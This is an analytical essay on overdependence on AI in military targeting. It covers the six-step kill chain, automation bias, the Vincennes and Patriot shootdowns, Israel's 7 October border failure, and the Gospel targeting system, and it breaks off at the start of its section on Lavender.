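# Human-machine teaming and machine-centric kill chains: the problem of overdependence on AI in military targeting

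## How a strike decision is made and where AI enters it

In human-machine teaming for military targeting, people and software share the work of finding targets, deciding whether to attack them and checking the results. Most of the software consists of decision-support systems, which gather data and propose targets or plans but leave the formal decision to a person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists Israel's Gospel and Lavender, Ukraine's Delta and the United States' Maven Smart System as examples in wartime use, but adds that most such military systems are still in research and development. Armed forces want these systems because they shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it. The concern is overdependence, which means relying on a tool more than its reliability warrants, or so much that people can no longer do the work well without it.

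*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) defines a human-machine team by a feedback loop in which each side changes what the other does. A tool such as an artillery piece does roughly what its gunner expects, whereas a drone that classifies objects by itself gives its operator new information to act on. Full autonomy lacks this interdependence, since people design and start the system and then step back. Kaushal and colleagues expect people to do better where context matters, and machines to do better at tasks that require volume, speed, precision or repetition. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) argues that the term should also cover software with no physical body. Most targeting software is of this kind.

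### The six steps of the kill chain

Militaries call the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain. The usual American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), this list of steps goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* now sets out all six steps. AI can play some part in each.

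To *find* is to detect something that may be worth attacking. Image-recognition software scans satellite pictures and drone video for vehicles, or for changes such as new traffic at a disused building. Language software translates intercepted messages, and the Atlantic Council reported that Ukrainian forces were already using it on Russian communications. It also cites a September 2021 statement by Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, that his service had put AI into a live kill chain for the first time, to recognise targets automatically.

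At the *fix* step, staff must positively identify the possible target, locate it precisely enough for a weapon, and estimate how long it will stay exposed. Software combines data from many sensors and registers to help them. It may match a telephone to a name, or score how likely a person is to belong to an enemy force. The US Air Force treats the identification decision as crucial to having a valid target, so an identification error matters more than most.

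Staff then *track* the target by keeping sensors on it continuously. Software can follow a vehicle across video feeds, or a person by face or gait. If the sensors lose the target, staff may have to repeat the fix step and possibly the find step.

The *target* step is often the longest. Staff check the proposed attack against the law of war, the rules of engagement and lists of protected sites, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. AI can rank candidate targets, recommend a weapon for each and draft courses of action. The Atlantic Council describes war games at a US Marine Corps school in which planners used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to refine possible courses of action.

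To *engage* is to confirm that the target is hostile, send the order to the crew or operator, and carry out the attack. Some weapons have their own recognition software. To *assess* is to work out what the attack did and whether to repeat it. The image-comparison methods used in the find step also work here, since both steps involve spotting what has changed. A wrong assessment leads staff to return to a target they have already destroyed or to forget one they missed.

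In practice the steps overlap and sometimes run backwards. One armed drone can perform nearly all of them, and staff may trace a vehicle back through recorded video to the base it came from.

### Planned targets and emerging targets

The six steps of the kill chain are the fast part of a slower process. In their doctrine on joint targeting, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) describe a cycle that begins with the commander's objectives and moves through target development, weapons analysis, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. The kill chain is part of execution, and how much work comes before it depends on the target.

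A planned target is one that staff know about in advance and schedule or prepare an attack on. Regional commands keep databases and electronic folders on such targets before any fighting starts, so reviewing a fixed site can take weeks or months, though the US Air Force does its detailed planning only roughly 72 to 96 hours ahead. A board validates each candidate target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Intelligence agencies can also vet a candidate, to catch a building whose function the command has misread. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this vetting optional because they reason that vetting every target would overload the agencies and take attention from the riskiest cases. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' conclusions.

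Emerging targets appear, or become important, too late to be included in the plan, such as when a missile launcher drives out of a tunnel or a commander arrives at a house. Staff may have only minutes to decide. The legal requirements and general standards for intelligence stay the same, but staff may have much less information about the target. The US Air Force warns that a rushed decision brings more risk, because staff have less time to coordinate and to think about the choice of munition or the direction of attack. It weighs this against the risk that the target will escape or kill friendly troops if staff wait.

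Planned targets also carry a hazard, which comes from the care that went into preparing them. On the day of the attack, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write, the steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", though they allow for changes and cancellation. Their doctrine tells staff to check that the location is right and that the target still serves a purpose. Whether anyone checks again what the building is depends on time and on somebody having a reason to doubt it. For an emerging target, AI saves minutes. For planned targets, its larger effect is on volume, since it can send many more candidates to the same reviewers.

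### Machine-centric and human-led targeting

Targeting processes range from machine-centric kill chains to human-led targeting. In a machine-centric kill chain, software sets the pace and determines the options and information available, while people approve or supervise its output. In human-led targeting, people frame the question, weigh the evidence and decide, using AI tools for parts of the work. A force can rely on software more for some steps than for others. For example, it might leave the search of satellite images almost entirely to software but have analysts build the case for each attack by hand.

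With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action, while with a human *on* the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor intervenes. These common terms describe the person's formal authority but not how much judgement they exercise.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story produced with the AI Now Institute, follows an analyst who is watching a disused community centre that software has flagged. A phone enters the area and sends a text. The machine translation contains the words "launching soon", and the duty translator is away, so the analyst has to accept the translation. Software matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, exactly the threshold for membership. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and skips some of it before confirming the rating, and command signs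 off.

There is a human in the loop at every decision in that story. But software picked the place, translated the message, named the man, scored him and selected the evidence. Now suppose the analyst had waited for the translator, asked a second source about the man and looked into what else goes on at the centre. The log would show the same approval. Airwars wrote the story as a warning, and it is no evidence of how often real staffs behave this way. It does show why "a person approved it" settles so little. To place a real process on the range, an investigator would need to know who chose the candidates, what the approver could look at outside the system, how long she had, and how often she and her colleagues said no. Even a low refusal rate is ambiguous, since it could mean rubber-stamping or good nominations. (A target nomination is the proposal of a person, object or place as a target,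 before anyone has checked and approved it.)

A serious argument for moving towards the machine-centric end is that staff officers have limited attention. Kaushal and colleagues argue that handing routine work to machines frees officers to understand the enemy's plans and develop options. An analyst who no longer stares at empty desert for ten hours may judge better when something appears. That benefit depends on the force using the freed time for judgement rather than for more targets.

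### Three forms of overdependence

Overdependence can arise when an individual trusts the screen too much, and people often treat it only as that person's fault. But time pressure can also make people depend on a screen they do not trust at all, and an organisation can come to depend on a tool whatever its members think of it.

The individual form of overdependence, called automation bias, has a large literature. It is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, when other evidence should have prevailed. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a user acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a user fails to act because no alert came. The opposite is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for AI, describes both in an essay for the Modern War Institute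 at West Point. Soldiers may refuse to use a system and so waste it, or give it "unearned trust" and lose the habit of questioning it. He suspects that inexperienced leaders will defer to it more than experienced ones.

Better software does not eliminate automation bias and may make it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate tool can still reduce the total number of errors, even if its users become more complacent. If a tool errs in 10 cases out of 100 and its users catch half of the errors, 5 remain. A better tool that errs in 2 cases out of 100 leaves only 2 errors even if its users catch none.

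Those error rates hold only in conditions like the ones in which they were measured. Brittleness is a sharp fall in a system's performance under conditions it was not built or trained for, such as new terrain, different light or an enemy who has changed his habits. If the better tool's errors rise from 2 to 30 in a new theatre, users who have stopped checking will approve all 30.

Pace and workload limit scrutiny regardless of how much an analyst trusts the software. Even a sceptical, well-trained analyst cannot test the evidence with three minutes per case and more cases waiting. Hawkins argues that commanders, too, have less time to understand the machine's reasoning as the decision cycle shortens, and feel pressed to decide on a partial understanding. Training in the psychology of trust will do little to help them. More time, more people or fewer nominations would help, but each would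 give up some of the speed for which the force bought the system.

An organisation becomes dependent more slowly. Kaushal and colleagues count it as an advantage that staffs can shrink as software takes over their functions, which lets lower-level headquarters control more forces. But if the software fails, the people who used to do the work have gone. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, think the greater danger of military AI is that its users become "irreversibly beholden" to it through a series of steps that nobody fully chose. They borrow an example from the military historian Martin van Creveld, in which armies adopted computers to manage an excess of information and the computers then produced more of it. Their essay argues from history and from analogies, such as supermarket self-checkouts, and does not document a headquarters that stopped functioning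 when its software did. The US Air Force nevertheless expects enemies to cut or degrade communications, and its doctrine calls for training airmen to plan and fight without them. Operating after a force has lost links, data, software or sensors is called operation in degraded mode.

### Why linked steps are fragile

A chain works only if every step works. Suppose each of the six steps succeeds 95% of the time, and a failure at one step has no bearing on the others. The chance that all six succeed is then

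0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.735,

or about 74%. The 95% is an illustration and not a measured rate. To get the whole chain to 95%, each step would have to succeed a little more than 99% of the time. Improving one step, say by installing an excellent image-recognition model, cannot make up for weakness in the rest.

The consequences of a failure depend on its type. If the sensors lose track of a truck, the chain stops and the force misses a chance to strike. But if staff mistake a bakery van for a weapons truck, the remaining steps can all work perfectly and still lead to a strike on the van, unless someone notices the mistake.

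The assumption that steps fail independently matters most here. If all six steps always failed together, the chain would complete 95% of the time instead of 74%, but later steps could no longer catch earlier errors. Suppose 5 nominations in 100 are wrong and three reviewers examine each one. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of the errors, 4 in 10,000 nominations are wrong and still get through. If the errors come from a bad database that all three reviewers consult, 5 in 100 get through, 125 times as many.

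A building that an army listed as a barracks may since have become a clinic. In that case, the find step retrieves the old entry, and the fix step confirms the coordinates, which are correct. Software ranks the site highly because it gives barracks high priority. The clinic is not on the no-strike list because the staff who keep the list work from the same records. The weapon hits the aimpoint, and the assessment reports the barracks destroyed. Each step has done its task correctly using the outdated record. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde compare this kind of precision to a fine Swiss watch set three hours slow.

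An independent check might have saved the clinic, but a fourth reviewer with access to the same database would not have. A check is independent if it uses information or reasoning that did not come from the system under review. For example, an analyst could examine a recent photograph without seeing the old label, or ask someone who knows the street.

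## Two air defence accidents: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Air defence crews handed parts of the kill chain to software long before intelligence staffs did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot among systems that have for decades been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions. Both use radar to follow aircraft and missiles, computers to sort them, and guided missiles to shoot them down. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, destroyed an Iranian airliner although their sensors had measured its flight correctly. In 2003 Patriot batteries in the Iraq war destroyed two allied aircraft after the software mistook them for missiles or reported missiles that did not exist. The usual reading, that the Vincennes crew trusted the machine too little and the Patriot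 crews trusted it too much, is roughly right for Patriot but only partly right for the Vincennes.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people on board, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Airlines shared the airport with the Iranian air force. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned US ships of a possible attack over the holiday weekend. The airliner left 27 minutes late and climbed steadily inside its assigned corridor.

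The Aegis system recorded what its radar measured and many of the buttons the crew pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators compared those recordings with the crew's testimony in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Much of the dispute concerns transponder codes, which an aircraft sends in reply to a radio query. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but the Airbus had no equipment for Mode II.

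| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, sending Mode III code 6760 | Label it "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders required for every track from Iran |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | Report a Mode II code that Iranian F-14s used; tag the aircraft as an F-14 on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Tell the task force they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
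| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain holds fire; warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Report that the aircraft is descending towards the ship |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Captain turns the firing key at five seconds past the minute |

Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds after the captain turned the key, at 13,500 feet and still climbing. Everyone on board died.

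The F-14 label began with a Mode II signal that appeared once on a separate indicator. Aegis never attached the signal to the airliner's track. The sailor who identified tracks had to set the distance from which the indicator accepted replies. He had set it to Bandar Abbas, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away. The indicator may therefore have picked up a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, found this plausible, though nobody could confirm it.

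The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from a petty officer whose console would have shown the altitude rising. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called this by far the most puzzling mistake. Three other crew members supported the petty officer, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached the conclusion independently. Fogarty had asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to examine the crew's perceptions, and Crist's endorsement of the report quotes the term "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a man certain he is watching an attack may reject numbers that do not fit.

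The recordings suggest another possible explanation. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474 and then adopted the number 4131 from another ship, the USS Sides. Minutes later a British destroyer assigned 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and someone on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots and the airliner at about 380, but two of the crew later remembered the airliner doing 445 and 450 knots. They also remembered it at 7,800 feet, a height that Aegis registered only after the missiles had struck. They may therefore have confused what they saw before the missiles hit with what they saw afterwards, though both explanations are guesses.

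The crew mostly failed to look at the correct data rather than overriding it. The large screens could not display altitude as it changed, and the figure appeared among other numbers on a small read-out at each console. Captain Will Rogers kept his own display on the gunboats and relied on what his air defence adviser told him. The adviser relied on the petty officers. He had worked with them before and testified that he "had no reason to doubt them". Hardly anything in the Department of Defense report suggests that these men distrusted Aegis, and they acted on each other's word and one odd reading from a machine.

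Sailors on the Sides, eighteen miles away, saw the same aircraft climbing and sending a Mode III code, and some took it for an airliner. Their captain did not need to identify it to judge that it posed no threat. He relied on its course relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. His decision was also easier because the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not in a gun battle.

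Better information was available on civil radio, where the airliner's pilot was talking normally to Iranian controllers. Listening to them would have been an independent check, but American ships in the Gulf had only one radio for civil frequencies. They kept it on the distress channel, and retuning it could take more than an hour. The ship's repeated warnings on the distress channel were a poor substitute because they gave a course and speed but did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

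### Whom the inquiry blamed

Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the gun battle and letting an airliner fly into it. He thought Rogers had acted reasonably, because an attacker might send civil codes or none, and even an aircraft at 13,000 feet could have attacked from nine miles away. He doubted that the false report of a descent was decisive. Crist agreed that Rogers had made the right decision given what he had been told, but wrote that the false report "may have been pivotal". He criticised the adviser for not glancing at the console in front of him. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named the adviser as Commander Lustig. A covering memorandum in the Department of Defense report nevertheless told Crist to withdraw an administrative censure, and Crowe found no culpable conduct on board.

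Crist seems to have the stronger argument in the disagreement about altitude. Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles, when he had permission to shoot, because the supposed fighter was emitting no radar signals. He might have waited again if anyone had told him that the aircraft was climbing. But he would have had to wait with less than a minute left, by Crist's estimate, and with warnings going unanswered.

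It is hard to say how far training and experience were to blame. The Navy had rated the Vincennes at its highest level of readiness. But it had also sent the ship to the Gulf at short notice, so the crew missed two exercises designed for ships going there, and the ship had never been in combat. In one exercise on the way, the crew sorted 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic mainly by a military code that friendly aircraft send, which gave them little practice at telling an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter.

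Rogers had also seated his best air defence officer beside him as adviser, which left an inexperienced officer in the post normally responsible for double-checking the reports. As the airliner approached, the inexperienced officer repeatedly pressed "engage" when the system was prompting him to select a weapon, and a colleague requested a guidance radar more than 20 times before the request went through. Crist thought the new arrangement was sound in itself but concluded that it had removed a check.

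Neither Crist nor Crowe found fault with the sensors. But Crowe wanted engineers to redesign the displays so that a captain could pick out crucial information and see at once whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### How Patriot fired on friendly aircraft

Patriot's software classifies a radar track by checking its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a transponder query against stored criteria. The crew chooses between a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

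The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for the Army for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he writes that a contractor's engineer told him the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where almost anything coming in would be hostile and a mistaken shot would matter little. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. Early studies, including Hawley's, found its automatic logic too brittle for use against aircraft, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use it.

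Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The Army was pleased with the system after the war, but Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he warned against relying on automatic mode, without success.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for identifying these missiles covered types from around the world and were too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's transponder did not answer, probably because of a fault. The battery's crew believed they were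 the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and not taught them to spot false alarms.

Commanders then tried to put a person back in the process by keeping the launchers on standby while Patriot stayed in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But his batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing its pilot. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

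Hawley counts these two among 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in that campaign. That is 18%, a terrible rate, although 11 cases are too few to estimate what it would have been over a longer war.

### Training, trust and design

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) summarises a 2005 review of Patriot by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board found that a series of human and machine failures had coincided. It blamed Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software, and said the Army preferred automatic mode for its speed.

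Hawley puts more weight on the institution. He says the Army trusted the system naively, did not prepare crews to supervise it, and failed to see that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one. A commanding general asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Telling operators to concentrate harder would not solve this, because they have little to do until they suddenly have to understand the whole situation. In automatic mode, Patriot also gave them few points at which they could influence an engagement short of stopping it.

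An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board knew the outcome when it judged him, and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. His view has considerable merit, though it comes from someone whose warnings the Army had ignored, and he says himself that the essay is mostly a personal story.

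*Machine Failing* (2024) traces both accidents back to how the military buys systems and develops software. The evidence above partly supports this, since the large screen without altitude, the indicator that did not follow its target, and the nearly all-or-nothing automatic mode were all designed that way. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, goes further and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. That is too strong, because the Army and the Navy ran similar systems in very different ways.

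### How the Army and the Navy divided the work

On paper, the two systems offer operators much the same choices. Kahn and colleagues match their modes one by one. In each system, people can identify tracks by hand, let software identify them, approve engagements that software proposes, or watch while the system fires by itself. The services differed in which modes they treated as normal.

An Army manual from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews had very little time to decide once the system had classified a track as a ballistic missile. Training relied more on rote drills than on judgement, and crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved an attack on a wrongly identified track. They quote Hawley's conclusion that with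 an inadequately trained crew, a semi-automatic system is "de facto a fully automated system".

The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify an aircraft, even when Aegis could do it automatically. In its training material, it warned them that the equipment that queries transponders might well be faulty, and told them to have other aircraft look at a contact if possible. But in a 1991 manual, it also told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they did not get the right reply. These instructions combined scepticism about the machine with a presumption of hostility. A similar presumption contributed heavily to the Vincennes shootdown, where every track from Iran started out as an assumed enemy. As Crowe pointed out, Rogers would have had to treat the airliner as a possible attacker even if nobody had ever said "F-14".

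Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to recognise this. The 1988 report does not go that far. Crowe wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that this remained a matter for human judgement. Aegis measured a climb and a transponder code, which fitted an airliner but did not prove the aircraft was one. The comparison between the two cases also rests on manuals and a handful of accidents, not on observation of many ordinary crews. It does show that a force can build trust or suspicion of automation into its routines, whatever the individual operator is like.

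### Would more human control have helped?

Human control does not reliably prevent such errors, but it changes what kind of errors occur. People made every important decision on the Vincennes, and 290 people died. The crew formed an explanation from a stray code, an intelligence warning and one another's reports, then interpreted everything else they heard to fit it. Patriot's software, by contrast, applied the wrong category or followed a false track. The F/A-18 error required both a person and a machine. Commanders had added a human step by keeping the launchers on standby, but because the system was in automatic mode, an officer's order launched a missile that the officer had not meant to fire.

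Here too, removing people from Aegis decisions would have exchanged one risk for another. One of the ship's automatic rules labelled unidentified tracks as assumed enemies only if they flew above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. The airliner came nowhere near those thresholds, but an F-14 approaching at 380 knots wouldn't have either. A ship that relied on this rule would have spared the airliner and missed the fighter.

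Human control sometimes helped. Rogers's decision not to fire at 20 miles left more than a minute to correct the mistake, and the captain of the Sides saw no reason to act. Formal inquiries rarely follow when an operator stops a wrong engagement, so we cannot tell from these accidents how often people prevent errors. Research also has not settled whether people tend to trust automation too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite evidence of both automation bias and algorithm aversion, with aversion growing as the stakes rise.

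As in the Airwars story, formal authority mattered less than what the operators had to work with. The crew that fired on the Tornado had the software's classification, no transponder signal from the aircraft and about a minute to decide. The adviser on the Vincennes had the correct altitude in front of him, but he was used to trusting what his colleagues told him. Besides time and independent information, people need a routine that makes them check that information.

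### Why planned strikes are different

Air defence crews answer a narrow question about an approaching object, and radar can measure its height, speed and course, which is most of what they need. The target of a planned strike is often a building or a person. No sensor measures whether a man belongs to an armed group, so staff have to infer it. They can be wrong even when every measurement is right, as with the clinic still listed as a barracks.

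Waiting is also more dangerous in air defence than in planned strikes. Rogers believed that his ship might be hit within a minute or two, and Patriot crews facing a real ballistic missile have no safe way to delay. This danger is the best argument for automatic engagement, and a strong one. Staff planning a strike on a warehouse that has stood in the same place for years rarely face such a choice. If they postpone the strike by a day to obtain a new photograph, they may lose some military advantage, but they are not usually risking their own lives. Crowe defended the Vincennes crew on the grounds that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, but that does not excuse a planning staff that had a week to check the data.

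Emerging targets fall in between. A missile launcher about to fire poses a problem similar to air defence, while a suspected commander asleep in a house mostly does not, even if the staff feel rushed.

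## Israel: the failure of 7 October 2023 and the targeting systems used in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled the Gaza Strip, led an attack on southern Israel that killed around 1,200 people. Israeli commanders had counted on sensors and intercepted messages to warn them. Within weeks the Israeli military was using software to propose buildings and people in Gaza as bombing targets. The border failure resembles what research on automation bias calls an error of omission, while critics of the bombing describe errors of commission.

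### A border watched from screens

Israel finished a $1.1 billion barrier along its 40-mile border with Gaza in 2021. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* describes a fence above and below ground with radar, cameras, sensors and remote-controlled weapons. Before the attack, the border was known as a leading example of how sensors and machine learning could reduce the need for human guards, according to The Conversation. Female soldiers at a command post watched the camera feeds, and Worldcrunch reports that they could call in troops or activate defences when something moved.

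Hamas attacked the links between the equipment and its operators. Its drones dropped explosives into the generators of communications towers and into some of the gun turrets, and its snipers fired at cameras and ammunition boxes, according to the Middle East Institute, which relied partly on footage from Hamas's armed wing. The attackers also jammed communications from the military's southern Gaza headquarters and fired about 3,000 rockets in 20 minutes. The barrage exceeded the capacity of Israel's air defences. It also drove troops into cover, according to soldiers' accounts in The Times of Israel's *Troops recount rockets forced them to hide, blinding the IDF*.

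One drone can disable both a camera and a gun if they need the same tower to reach their operators, so cameras, guns and radar may be less separate as layers of defence than they look. The same problem arises when three reviewers rely on one bad database. Few soldiers were on the ground to provide a fallback. According to Ynet, the military's investigators found that the barrier had created a false sense of security and that confidence in it led to fewer troops along the border. Headquarters also lost track of the fighting. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the military learned only later that Hamas had put the Gaza Division, which monitored the border, out of action for several hours.

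### Why silence reassured commanders

Hamas members had also stopped using phones and computers for sensitive business and met in rooms guarded against electronic spying, Avivi, the founder of a hawkish group of former Israeli commanders, told PBS. The army meanwhile firmly believed that an intelligence warning would precede any Palestinian attack, according to TRT World's report on the military's inquiry.

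A lack of warnings is reassuring only if an attack would probably have triggered one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose commanders put the chance of a major attack in a given month at 1 in 100 and believe their intelligence would detect 95% of such attacks in advance. If no warning comes, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. But if the enemy has learned to hide and the true detection rate is 20%, the chance is still about 1 in 125, so overrating their sensors has led the commanders to underestimate the risk by a factor of about 16.

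On the evening before the attack, however, Israeli SIM cards became active inside Gaza, which would let fighters communicate once they had crossed the border. Israeli intelligence detected this, according to Israel365 News, but nobody raised an alert. The Times of Israel reports that border guards did not act on a message about a surge in Hamas's communication networks, presumably because they never received it or did not read it. More sensors would hardly have helped, because people seem to have interpreted the data in light of what they already believed about Hamas. The Vincennes crew similarly took an airliner for part of the attack they were expecting.

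### What the inquiries blamed

The Israeli military published partial findings in February 2025. According to Dawn (2025), its investigators concluded that it had concentrated on other fronts, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, and had relied too heavily on "intelligence, barriers, and defensive measures alone". The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists overreliance on technological surveillance as one of six findings. The others include underestimating Hamas, missing warning signs and being unprepared. The commission that examined Israel's failures in the October 1973 war had found the same three kinds of failure. A military can therefore misjudge its enemy without advanced technology. Reliance on the barrier better explains why so few soldiers were at the border and why the defence collapsed so fast.

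Eyal Zamir, the military's chief of staff, set up a committee that reviewed 25 of these inquiries. It rated five as unfit to learn from, eleven as partial and nine as thorough, Ynet reports. The inquiry into the defensive concept along the Gaza border was among the nine, so the criticism of the barrier probably rests on some of the better work. The committee did not examine political leaders or other security agencies, and Zamir said its findings were "not the final word", according to Israel National News.

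### Sariel's book and the human bottleneck

Some former intelligence leaders also attribute the failure partly to the reorganisation of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, which Yossi Sariel commanded from February 2021. For the Washington Post investigation *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, Dwoskin (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people. Three of them said that the unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders who seemed resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. Her interviews also suggest that by October 2023, 60% of the unit's staff held engineering and technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier.

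Junior analysts had once been free to take a warning over their bosses' heads, but two former senior leaders told Dwoskin that this culture had eroded. An experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. This complaint is specific and concerns a human warning that did not get through, though people who lost an argument about reform may be too ready to blame the reform. Sariel, who said in September 2024 that he would step down, declined to comment.

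Sariel had set out his ideas in *The Human-Machine Team*, published in 2021 under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by an Israeli-Palestinian news site and its partner Local Call, attributes the book to him as the unit's commander, citing five sources in the unit. His central complaint is a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. He argues that an army cannot produce enough targets per day in a war, however many people it assigns. He proposes a "target machine" that would use phone contacts, photographs, social media and battlefield information to find people who resemble known militants, though people would still decide whether to attack. He also foresaw "smart borders" and thought that software could replace 80% of the analysts who specialise in foreign languages within five years.

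A shortage of analysts to search satellite photographs is a bottleneck worth removing. But part of the delay in approving a target is the time people need to notice mistakes. If an army treats that delay only as a problem, the approver has little chance to correct the machine.

The book mostly described a programme that was already under way. Unit 8200 had experimented with data science for more than seven years before Sariel took command, and Dwoskin's sources date Lavender, the system that scores people, to 2020.

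### How Gospel proposes a place to bomb

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, Israel's military had run short of targets in earlier wars and created a directorate of several hundred soldiers and analysts to build a bank of them before the next war.

The process starts with a shared database called "the pool", which holds intercepted communications, satellite footage and other intelligence. Hundreds of algorithms search this material and feed their estimates into Gospel, which analysts can query. In Dwoskin's example, an image-recognition program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits, and did a week's work in 30 minutes. Gospel then gives coordinates, an analyst vets them, and a senior officer adds the target to the bank.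 Under the older rules, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it.

OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the directorate can send approved targets to ground commanders' phones through an app called Pillar of Fire. Another program, Fire Factory, speeds up air strike planning, according to IEMed (2025).

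Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the targeting system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. He was promoting the system, and comparing a whole year with days of war exaggerates the gain. Still, the pace of bombing rose. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* cites the military's figure of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day, compared with roughly 136 a day in 2021.

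Officers from the earlier wars recalled that the air force had run out of worthwhile targets after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. These shortages had limited the bombing without anyone planning it, and faster target nomination removed that limit. A member of the targeting directorate told +972 Magazine that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. Kaushal and colleagues hoped that automation would give officers more time to think, but by this account officers used automation to produce more targets instead.

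### How Lavender reportedly scores a person

Most public information about the wartime use of Lavender, which identifies people as potential targets, comes from anonymous testimony. +972 Magazine interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of AI targeting. Fortune (2024) retold their account but could not verify it.

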